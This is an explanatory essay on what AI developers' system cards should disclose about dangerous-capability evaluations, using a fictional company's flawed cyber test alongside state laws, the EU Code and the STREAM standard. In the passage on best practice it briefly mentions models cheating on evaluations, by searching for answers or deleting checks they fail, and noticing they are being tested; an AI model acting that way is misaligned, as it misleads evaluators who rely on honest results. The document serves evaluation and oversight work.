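# What public system cards should say about capability evaluations and their limits

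## What a system card is and why its capability claims matter

A system card is the public document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model, what safeguards it added, and why it decided to release or withhold the model. Developers also call these documents model cards, safety cards or model reports, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats them all as one kind of document.

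Some findings in a system card concern what a model tends to do, such as how often it misleads a user, or what its safeguards block. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do at all, whether or not anybody wants it to, such as finding a flaw in a web browser or planning a virology experiment. These results can change what a company does. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because its own testing had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework, it encrypted the model's saved copies and paused any internal work that did not meet its new controls, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

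Outsiders can seldom rerun the tests behind decisions like these. For most people the card is the evidence.

### From model cards to system cards

The idea began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should attach a record of one or two pages. They had in mind commercial vision systems that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a failure that came out only after people had begun to use the systems. Their template had nine headings, covering the model's details, its intended use, the factors across which its performance might vary (age, sex, skin type, conditions of use), the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. They filled it in for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic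 comments. They expected readers to range from engineers comparing models to people seeking a remedy after a model had affected them.

Someone reading the card for a smile detector wants to know how well it detects smiles and for whom. A large language model can do an open-ended range of things, many of which its developer never planned, so readers of its card need to know what someone who tries hard could do with it. The original template has no real place for this information. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the template does not tie each capability to the benchmark, prompts and metric behind it, and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

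Meta introduced system cards in 2022 for products in which several models work together, since a card for one model cannot show what the whole product does. OpenAI later made a similar argument, that a system's effects depend on usage rules, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, describes both episodes and compares what developers were then disclosing. Meta had broken down LLaMA's training data by source, to the half percentage point, but for LLaMA 2 it described only a new mix of public data. OpenAI had declined to give GPT-4's size or architecture. NTIA complained that such differences made it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Disclosure gaps extended beyond famous models. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of model cards, which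 found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

Since then the best-known cards have grown much longer. The Mythos Preview card has at least 245 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has at least 316, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has 212. (Fable is the same model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards.) The September card has about 30 pages on catastrophic risks, 14 on cyber, 50 on the model's alignment, 27 on its possible welfare and 40 on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic also publishes a separate risk report covering all its models, and uses the card to explain what the new model changes. Other developers write much less. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system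 cards and found that the system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, though some reported dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful.

Cards also change after publication, so anyone who cites one should give the date of the version. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic took sixteen days to notice that the summary of its June card rated alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low". The September card raises the rating to "low" and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. A reader who had only the uncorrected June summary for comparison would have seen no change.

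### From a test to a sentence on the card

Harrow, a fictional company, is about to release a model called Harrow-2. The company starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and which AI capability would help them. In this one, an extortionist with no training in computer security uses the model to break into a small hospital's network and lock its records. Harrow's safety framework, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a capability threshold for this threat. If the model can guide an untrained person through the whole break-in, Harrow must add stronger safeguards.

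No single test covers all of that, so Harrow plans a battery, a set of evaluations meant to cover the threat model together. It consists of a quiz of 200 security questions, 40 practice computers that each contain a flaw to exploit, and a trial in which untrained volunteers attack a mock hospital network, half of them with the model's help. Before running anything, Harrow writes down how each result may be used. The quiz is for exploration only, the practice computers may support a conclusion, and the volunteer trial determines whether the model meets the threshold. "Lane assignment" is a working term for this step, which prevents Harrow from later giving a test more weight because it came out well. The plan still has a coverage gap, a part of the threat model that no valid test covers. It doesn't test whether the model can talk a nurse into giving up a password, although a real extortionist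 might well start there.

The next step is elicitation, which uses prompting, tools, extra training and a computing budget to bring out the model's best performance. Harrow uses a helpful-only model, a version that refuses very little, because the ordinary version would refuse to attack anything and score zero regardless of its skill. Harrow connects the model to scaffolding (also called a harness), the software that runs the model's tools, manages its context and lets it take many steps in a row.

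Harrow-2 breaks into 6 of the 40 computers, or 15%. This score means little on its own. Harrow had set two thresholds in advance. A score of 30 or more (the rule-in score) would be strong evidence that the capability is present, and a score of 4 or less (the rule-out score) would be strong evidence that it is absent. Harrow-2's score meets neither threshold. Harrow also has a baseline, a reference performance to compare the score with, from a group of security students who broke into 18 computers.

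An engineer then reads the logs and finds that the harness crashed on 14 of the computers before the model had entered a command. Harrow-2 therefore solved 6 of the 26 it attempted, about 23%. If the other 14 had run properly, its total could have been anywhere from 6 to 20, a range that extends from below the students' score to above it. Harrow could have caught the fault with a control, a comparison run that shows whether a test detects the capability when it is present and stays negative when it is absent. It could have run a known working attack through the same harness, then tried that attack on a repaired computer. It did neither, so its battery is unqualified, meaning that controls and checks have not shown that the tests measure what they claim to measure. The battery is also incomplete, because Harrow ran short of time and dropped the volunteer trial.

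The system card should report that Harrow-2 broke into 6 of 40 practice computers, that the harness failed on 14, and that the volunteer trial, the one test meant to decide whether the model reached the cyberattack threshold, never ran. It should also say that Harrow does not know which side of the threshold the model falls on. If the card says only that "Harrow-2 did not reach our threshold for cyberattacks", a reader will take that as a finding about the model. If Harrow has good reason to keep the details of the flaws secret, an independent body can inspect them and publish an attestation, a statement that it has checked what the card leaves out.

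Real cards follow the same pattern but draw on more evidence. One of Anthropic's threat models, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical education who use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. For the September card, Anthropic combined red teaming (experts and non-experts probing the model for dangerous help) with three automated tests, and used an earlier helpful-only version where refusals would have lowered the scores. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic treats as notable. On a virology quiz with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that slip past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for 1 pathogen out of 10, well short of the lower of two levels of concern.

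In the detailed section, Anthropic concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. A few pages earlier, it admits that full confidence is difficult and explains that it has treated previous models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution. In the executive summary, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but adds that there is some uncertainty in its judgment on chemical and biological risks. The claim is firmer in the summary than in the detailed section, and the summary is probably what most people read.

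### Overstatement and understatement

A system card overstates a capability when it says the model can do something the tests did not establish, and understates one when it treats a failed or weak test as proof that the model can't do it. Harrow could make either mistake with the same result of 6 out of 40, by writing "Harrow-2 can break into hospitals" or "Harrow-2 cannot carry out cyberattacks".

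The second is the more obvious danger. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out, and McCaslin and colleagues note that published reports often don't give readers enough information to tell which. A regulator who believes Harrow takes no action on the model. A hospital that buys the model connects it to sensitive systems without extra precautions. Network defenders lose months they could have spent fixing flaws that the model will soon make easy to find, and patients who will never read a system card bear the consequences. If Harrow has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back.

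Overstating a model's capabilities also does harm, though more slowly. Regulators spend scarce staff time on a threat that doesn't exist, or restrict a useful product. Customers pay for security work that the model can't do. Defenders may lose access to a tool they could have used, or prepare for the wrong attack. The public hears a false alarm and takes the next warning less seriously. Developers have motives both to overstate and to understate capabilities, sometimes in the same document, because impressive benchmark scores sell a model and reassuring risk findings clear it for release.

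The same test can understate or overstate a model's capability. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading of its DNA-screening test may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not yield a functioning virus. It intends to drop the test from future cards.

Two other results in the September card show how a developer can avoid overclaiming. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (models score so near the top that it no longer separates them) and the targets were simulated people. In the other, biologists worked with AI experts for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the three generalist teams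 from that of the two specialist teams, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Five teams and one crop disease are too few to show that the model replaces specialists, and Anthropic concludes only that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap "in this scenario".

Even when the stakes are catastrophic, a developer should not overstate what its tests showed, because it can decide to be cautious without claiming that a danger has been proven. Anthropic, for example, applies strong safeguards to a model that may have CB-1 capabilities without asserting that the tests proved them. People can see the drawbacks of those safeguards and argue about them. If the developer instead exaggerates the evidence out of caution, readers can't tell what anyone measured.

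A threshold decision can mislead even when it is right, because it is only a yes or a no. In its June system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, but warned in the next sentence that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Quoting the judgment without the warning understates the finding.

### Reporting quality, test quality and safety

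A system card can describe bad tests thoroughly. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, covers only how well a developer reports its evaluations, and they state explicitly that it does not address the quality of the tests or of the conclusions about risk. Harrow could publish every quiz question, every log and the exact time of all 14 crashes, and score well on disclosure, but its test battery would be no better at detecting the capability. A convincing report also does not guarantee honest testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated the emissions data and testing for its diesel cars.

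Developers also sometimes mention tests without publishing the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, complained that Google did this in its account of Gemini 3 Pro, withholding the results of tests from which it had learned a lot. He found several instances of the same omission in Anthropic's 150-page card of November 2025. Those tests may have been excellent, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

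Whether a model is safe to release depends on its safeguards, who gets access and how it behaves, not on how clearly its capabilities are reported. OpenAI states plainly that Astra has a dangerous capability: with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Good results don't prove that a model is safe either. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section on Astra's alignment to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

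In practice, readers have to start with the reporting because it is the only one of the three they can judge directly from the document. A full account lets an outside expert find the crashed harness and discount the score. If the card gives only Harrow's one tempting sentence, nobody can tell whether the volunteers succeeded, failed or never attempted the task.

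## What laws and reporting standards require, and what may be withheld

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to report on catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These laws specify who must report, to whom, and the penalties for misleading, but they contain much less on how to describe a test. Voluntary standards cover this in far more detail, but nobody enforces them. Harrow, the fictional company whose harness crashed on 14 of 40 practice computers, could probably comply with the California and New York statutes without mentioning the crashes.

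### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

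Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs to include only a web address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. None of these items describes what the model is able to do. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its own safety framework. It may meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

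The statute requires "summaries" but doesn't specify which version of the model the developer must test, how hard it must try to bring out a capability, or whether it must mention what it left untested. The framework creates a firmer duty, because a large developer must publish one and comply with it. If Harrow promises in its framework to run a volunteer trial before every release, skipping the trial breaks the law. The law adds very little if Harrow promises only "appropriate testing", so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague.

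The reporting duty also has a high harm threshold. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Harrow's threat model involves an extortionist using the model, so it probably falls outside the definition regardless of the number of victims. The definition covers someone who uses a model to build one of these weapons but seems not to cover someone who uses one to hack a hospital.

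The ban on false statements is the most useful clause for readers of system cards. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not make such a statement about following its own framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Harrow was tempted to write that Harrow-2 "did not reach our threshold for cyberattacks", which is true in the sense that nobody ran the deciding trial. But if the framework promises that trial, the sentence implies that Harrow ran it, and the state could argue that it misleads people about compliance. An employee who had read the crash logs would have trouble defending the sentence as reasonable, as the exemption requires.

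The maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million as the bill moved through the California Legislature, according to a legislative committee analysis. For a company large enough to be subject to all the bill's duties, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. According to the same analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made public developers' assessments of the risk from models they use internally. Developers now send a summary in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and it is exempt from public-records requests. The public report is due only when a model is deployed, so capabilities that a model has before deployment, or that appear in a model the company never releases, may be described only in the confidential summary.

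New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's wording, including the size thresholds, the contents of the report and the ban on misleading statements. The governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But New York requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds and assessments, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers need the state's agreement to depart from the three-monthly schedule for internal-use summaries, while in California they only have to announce a reasonable departure. Only the Attorney General can sue, and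 penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that breaks its own framework also commits a violation.

New York's bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to check compliance, but a later amendment removed this, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Department of Financial Services can write regulations, and the law specifically mentions additional publication requirements among those the department may consider. If New York ever requires cards to include crash counts or confidence intervals, it will probably do so through these regulations.

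As of December 2026, the Act is not yet in force. Large developers can already register through a state portal, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The Paypers reports that Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time, imposes similar duties, and also requires an independent audit of safety compliance. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. The audit would catch Harrow's missing trial if the framework had promised one, but it might not catch a badly designed quiz, because a company can follow its own procedure exactly and still measure the wrong thing.

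### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can meet those duties by signing a Code of Practice, or show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to produce a Model Report before release. The report must document in detail how the developer identified and analysed the risks, how the model behaves, what outside evaluators did and what safeguards are in place. The developer has to update it as the risks change.

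This report goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. A signatory has to publish only a high-level summary of the Model Report, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks. It can skip the summary if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The European regulator may therefore learn much more about a model than any Californian official does, even though Californians have a stronger claim to a public summary than Europeans do.

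The Code also goes further than the two state statutes on test quality. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the Code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result comes from the model rather than a fault in the set-up. It has external validity if the result carries over to real conditions. It is reproducible if another team would get the same result by following the same steps. Harrow's test of the practice computers lacks internal validity because of the crashes.

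The Code also requires signatories to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to leave a safety margin for several kinds of error, including under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what the model can do. A developer whose model scores just below its threshold after an afternoon of prompting would find it hard to argue that its margin was adequate. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith.

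The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access, order a recall, or fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The voluntary standards

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published for chemical and biological evaluations, is the most helpful guide for a developer deciding what to write about a particular test. Three of the team separately expanded an earlier checklist by one of its members, then merged the results. Next, 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people used a near-final version to score two real model reports, to see whether different readers would give the same grades, and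 the team revised the wording that caused problems.

The result has 28 criteria in six groups: three on the threat a test relates to, nine on how the test was built and graded, three on elicitation, three on the model's scores, five on baselines and five on interpretation. Some are alternatives. A test graded by people must meet different criteria from a test graded by another model, and a card must either describe its human baseline or explain why it has none. A multiple-choice quiz with a human baseline must meet 20 of the 28.

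Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A card that meets the minimum scores 0.5, one that also supplies all or most of the rest scores 1, and one that falls short of the minimum scores 0. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it scores 1 on every applicable criterion, and they added the half point only to recognise good-faith efforts. They count only what is in the card itself, because they think readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence from several places. If university researchers have published a human baseline for a benchmark and the developer's card leaves it out, the card gets no credit for it.

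The standard covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would extend fairly easily to subjects such as cybersecurity, but they warn that meeting it isn't enough for red teaming or for trials with human volunteers. For volunteer trials they offer only preliminary advice, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. The card should disclose a trial's limits, such as lasting days when real attackers would have months, or using a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend borrowing from CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials in medicine.

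A bigger gap, which matters a good deal for Harrow, is that a reader using STREAM grades only the evaluations that appear in the card. An evaluation that the developer planned and then dropped is never graded. Harrow could abandon its volunteer trial, describe the quiz thoroughly and get an excellent score for the quiz. The criteria on interpretation might reveal some of this, because they require the card to explain which evidence supports its conclusions and what would have changed them. But none of the 28 criteria requires a control run or a list of what is missing.

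The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It is closer to a laboratory manual, written for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its strongest advice is about elicitation. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until the score goes up and then reports that score, the score reflects those adjustments as well as the model. *Best Practice* calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends avoiding it by splitting the test items into separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at beforehand, for a final run.

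Harrow's 200-question quiz might then have 5 questions for experiments, 145 for tuning and 50 for the reported score. The drawback of this advice is that a score from 50 questions is about half as precise as one from 200. According to the document, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items usually matters more.

The rest of the document is mostly about catching mistakes. Evaluators should start with small runs, keep full logs, and read the transcripts of failures and odd results. They should look for models that cheat, such as by searching for answers online or deleting checks they fail, and report any sign that a model has noticed it is in a test. An evaluator who followed this advice would have found Harrow's crashes during the first small run. The document deliberately leaves out how to interpret results. It also excludes red teaming, volunteer trials and agentic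 tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests. Harrow's test on practice computers is agentic, so strictly the advice applies only to the quiz.

The network built its document partly on NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network was still linking to that draft in July, so a card that claims to follow NIST AI 800-2 should give the version. The guide covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST warns that these cannot meet every objective.

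Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025. As McCaslin and colleagues describe them, the cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing power and data the evaluators had, and whether anyone reviewed the work. This information matters because "External experts found no serious risk" is stronger evidence if the experts had six weeks and a helpful-only model than if they had a weekend and the public chatbot. But a record of the circumstances can't replace an account of what the test measured.

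| | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | STREAM | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Safety margin must allow for under-elicitation | No specific rule | Methods, tools and resource limits | Tune on separate items; record every setting tried |
| Model version | Name and version in documentation for the AI Office | Report due for each new or substantially modified model; no rule on the version tested | Versions tested, and how they differ from the released one | Version, provider and settings |
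| Controls | Tests must have internal validity | No specific rule | Checks on graders, and a human baseline or a reason for having none; no control run | Small trial runs, transcript review, automated graders checked against people |
| Uncertainty | Safety margin must allow for it | No specific rule | Confidence interval or similar, and number of runs | Standard errors or intervals; repeated trials |
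| Coverage gaps | Developer must draw up scenarios for each risk | No specific rule | Limits of each reported test; no list of dropped tests | State what the definition of the capability excludes |
| Interpretation | Developer must judge whether the risk is acceptable | Summary of results; no misleading statements | Conclusions, what would have changed them, disagreements | Outside its scope |

The two statutes are the rules that require a public report with every new frontier model, but their column is the emptiest. A company could fill most of the gaps in that column by promising in its safety framework to follow STREAM, because it would then be legally bound to keep that promise. The requirements would still not include a control run or a list of abandoned tests.

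### What a card may leave out

Developers are plainly right to omit some details, because a biological evaluation good enough to be informative may contain the information it is meant to keep from people. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of hazardous detail include how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. To show that a developer can remove such material and still inform the reader, they wrote a sample test item about modifying a pathogen and blacked out the organism, the genes and the procedure. They left the structure of the question visible, gave the approximate length of each missing passage, and noted that the item was of average difficulty for the test. A reader can still tell that the model had to write several hundred words of laboratory protocol, which is much harder than picking an answer from a list.

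Test questions also lose their value once they are public. Later models may train on them and then score well from memory, which evaluators call contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this problem. If Harrow printed all 200 quiz questions in its card, it would probably have to write a new quiz for Harrow-3. It can still publish one typical question and describe the others.

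Trade secrets are harder to judge. The scaffolding that gets the best performance out of a model in a dangerous-capability test may be the same software that makes the company's product good, so the company has a real interest in keeping it private. But readers need this information to decide whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak testing, and a company loses nothing by calling something a trade secret.

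California and New York accept all of these reasons. Both states allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Neither state's redaction clause requires it to give that text to anyone. The European Code is stricter, at least for the safety framework, which a signatory must give to the AI Office complete and unredacted within five business days of confirming it.

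The American rule is also easy to avoid. It applies when a developer removes information from a document, and the documents in question are summaries. If Harrow never mentions the crashes in its summary, it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission.

A good card would explain the omission anyway. Harrow might write that it has removed the names of the vulnerable programs on all 40 practice computers because some of the flaws have no fix yet, and that it has removed nothing about how the runs went. Readers would then know what is missing and could judge whether the reason justifies each omission. The number of runs, the confidence intervals, the version of the model, the number of times the harness crashed and the fact that a trial never took place are almost never hazardous, so the risk of misuse is a poor reason for leaving them out.

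### Attestation and the trust it requires

McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that are too dangerous to publish. A developer loses no credit for withholding such details if it confirms in the card that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body supplies a statement about them. They suggest this particularly for elicitation, because the best evidence that testers tried hard may be a description of methods that should not be published. This goes further than the American redaction rules because someone outside the company must see the withheld material.

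The proposal leaves the content of the statement fairly open, but the value of the arrangement depends on that content. If an institute writes of Harrow, "We reviewed the evaluation and found it rigorous," the statement is nearly useless. It would be more useful to write, "We read the logs of all 40 runs and repeated six of them. The harness failed on 14. We did not examine the quiz." Readers would then know what a second party checked, how it did so, and what it did not check.

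A sceptic will reply that, even with the better statement, readers who doubted Harrow must now trust the institute. If Harrow chose the institute, paid it and decided which files it would see, the signature may offer little assurance. The corporate scandals that McCaslin and colleagues cite support this objection. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and an outside checker who saw only the reassuring data might well have approved it. Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests would have fooled even a checker who saw every result.

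This is a good argument against weak attestation, and it shows what stronger attestation would need. The outside body should say who pays it and who chose the files. Where it can, it should also run some of the tests itself, because reading the files won't expose a rigged test. Readers still have to trust the outside body, but believing a narrow factual statement from people who don't profit from the release takes less trust than believing a company about its own product. Hazardous material was never going to be published, so attestation should be compared with the realistic alternative, a redacted passage that nobody outside the company has seen, and it is clearly better than that.

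The same reply does not work for information that is harmless to publish. If Harrow can safely publish its crash count, an institute's assurance that the count is acceptable is less useful than the count itself.

It is not yet clear who will do this work. Illinois' auditors will start in 2027. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Either could inspect what a card leaves out, but this would help the card's readers only if the inspector published what it checked.

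## Stating in advance what each test can show

An outside inspector can confirm that Harrow-2 answered 142 of 200 quiz questions correctly. To judge whether that score is alarming, a reader of the card also needs to know which danger the quiz is a proxy for, and what score Harrow would have found alarming before it saw the result. If Harrow sets that threshold afterwards, with a release date a week away, it will probably find reasons to choose a number above 142, such as 150.

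### Connecting a test to a threat

The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al.) opens with three criteria on threat relevance, meaning how a test connects to a particular route to harm.

The standard first requires the developer to state which capability each test measures and which threat model it informs. To earn the minimum half point, the developer must name a type of attacker, a means of attack and the AI capabilities that would help, so "biological misuse" alone is not enough. The standard's model answer describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, who want to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens but lack the laboratory technique. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test suits the threat and admit any major gap between the two. The invented developer in the model answer uses questions about troubleshooting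 virology experiments because its consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step for an attacker. It acknowledges that the questions don't specifically include pathogens previously used as weapons.

At minimum, the next criterion requires the developer to state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the capability. If the test isn't core to the safety assessment, the developer can say so and need not add anything else. Otherwise, to get full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would count as evidence, justify them briefly, and state whether it chose them before or after the run. The developer must also disclose whether it interprets the scores differently from the people who designed the test.

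Finally, the developer must print at least one example question with a sample answer, blacking out hazardous parts if necessary. To earn full credit, it must also say whether the example is typical in difficulty and relevance. If Harrow printed only its hardest question, readers would greatly overestimate what 142 means.

### Why low and high scores carry different weight

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate score ranges with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with a science degree score 60%. Before running the test, the developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence for it and would call for further testing, so no score on this test would rule it in.

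The test stands in for fixing a real experiment that has gone wrong, but picking an answer from a list is easier. A model that can't match novices on the test therefore almost certainly can't fix a real experiment. A model that does well might have the real skill, or might just be good at picking answers. Also, about 30% of the invented questions concern techniques that most attackers would never use.

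A low score on a test can be much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the dangerous skill would score below 60% only 2 times in 100, and a model without it would do so 40 times in 100. A model without the skill is then 20 times as likely to score below 60% as a model with it (40 ÷ 2), but a model with the skill is only about 1.6 times as likely to score 60% or more as a model without it (98 ÷ 60). Someone who started at even odds that the model has the skill would put the probability at about 5% after the low score and 62% after the high one.

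The rule-out depends heavily on the assumption that a capable model would fail only 2 times in 100. If the testers used clumsy prompts, and a capable model would therefore fail 30 times in 100, the same low score would leave about a 43% chance that the model has the capability. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a capability only if the testers worked hard to bring out the model's best performance.

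The imbalance reverses when a test is as hard as the real task, and success becomes stronger evidence than failure. Suppose testers ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a fully patched browser and use it to take over the computer. One success would nearly prove that the model has this capability, because it would have done the task itself. A failure after two days might mean only that the model needed more time.

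The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an association of large AI developers, sorts assessments partly by what they can show. In a bottleneck assessment, developers test the model for a skill that experts believe attackers lack. If the model lacks it too, the bottleneck remains and the risk is low. If the model has it, developers may add precautionary safeguards or test further. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the attack with and without the model. A simulation doesn't require developers to assume which skill is the bottleneck, and a high result gives some measure of the danger. However, it takes far more people and time than a bottleneck assessment.

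A developer can also make a relative assessment, which takes less work, by comparing a new model with one it has already judged. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes doing this for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that it tested for chemical and biological risks with automated tests only. It estimated that Haiku was much less able than three larger models to help develop novel weapons. Those models had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for such help, so it concluded that Haiku hadn't either.

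That is a reasonable way to save effort, but any mistake about the larger models carries over to Haiku. The ranking also had an exception, since Haiku beat one of the three at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although Anthropic adds that it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

### Three lanes for test results

A rule-out score indicates how strongly a result counts against one capability. It does not specify what the developer will do with the result, and McCaslin and colleagues say that no single evaluation has to be sufficient. Lane assignment, the working term for deciding this before the run, has no exact published equivalent. The closest are STREAM's statement of whether a test is "core to the safety assessment" and its rule-in and rule-out statements. STREAM recommends setting score ranges beforehand, but a developer can meet the criterion by admitting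 that it set them afterwards.

A test is decisive if its result can settle, under a rule the developer has already written, whether to treat the model as having reached a capability threshold. To classify a test as decisive, the developer needs a named threat model, a rule-in or rule-out score with a reason for it, and evidence that the test works. The developer should also have checked that an attacker couldn't easily cause the harm without the skill being tested, and have given a dated copy of the rule to someone outside the company.

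A test used as supporting evidence can strengthen or weaken a conclusion but can't settle it. The developer still needs to connect the test to a threat and say in advance which results would raise or lower its concern. It should also name the other evidence the conclusion requires.

Almost any test can be reported as exploratory, even a brand-new one, as long as the developer describes it honestly and doesn't use the result to argue for the conclusion. An alarming exploratory result is still a good reason to run a better test, or to add safeguards while doing so.

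Harrow's test on 40 practice computers could belong to any of the three categories, and what Harrow may write about the same score depends on the category. Suppose the harness works properly and Harrow-2 breaks into 3 of the computers. If Harrow has just built the test and doesn't know how a competent attacker would do, the test is exploratory. Harrow can report the 3 break-ins and say that it is still developing the test.

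Harrow classed the test as supporting evidence, with a rule-out score of 4 and a rule-in score of 30. It can therefore write that a score of 3 is strong evidence that the model can't break into computers of this kind by itself. It can add that the score counts towards a finding that Harrow-2 is below the cyberattack threshold, if the volunteer trial supports the same finding.

Harrow would have to promise that any score of 4 or less puts the model below the threshold before it could treat the test as decisive. It shouldn't promise that, however well the test works, because the extortionist in its threat model may not need to exploit software. He could phone a ward and talk a nurse into giving him a password, and a model that can't exploit a single software flaw might still coach him through the call.

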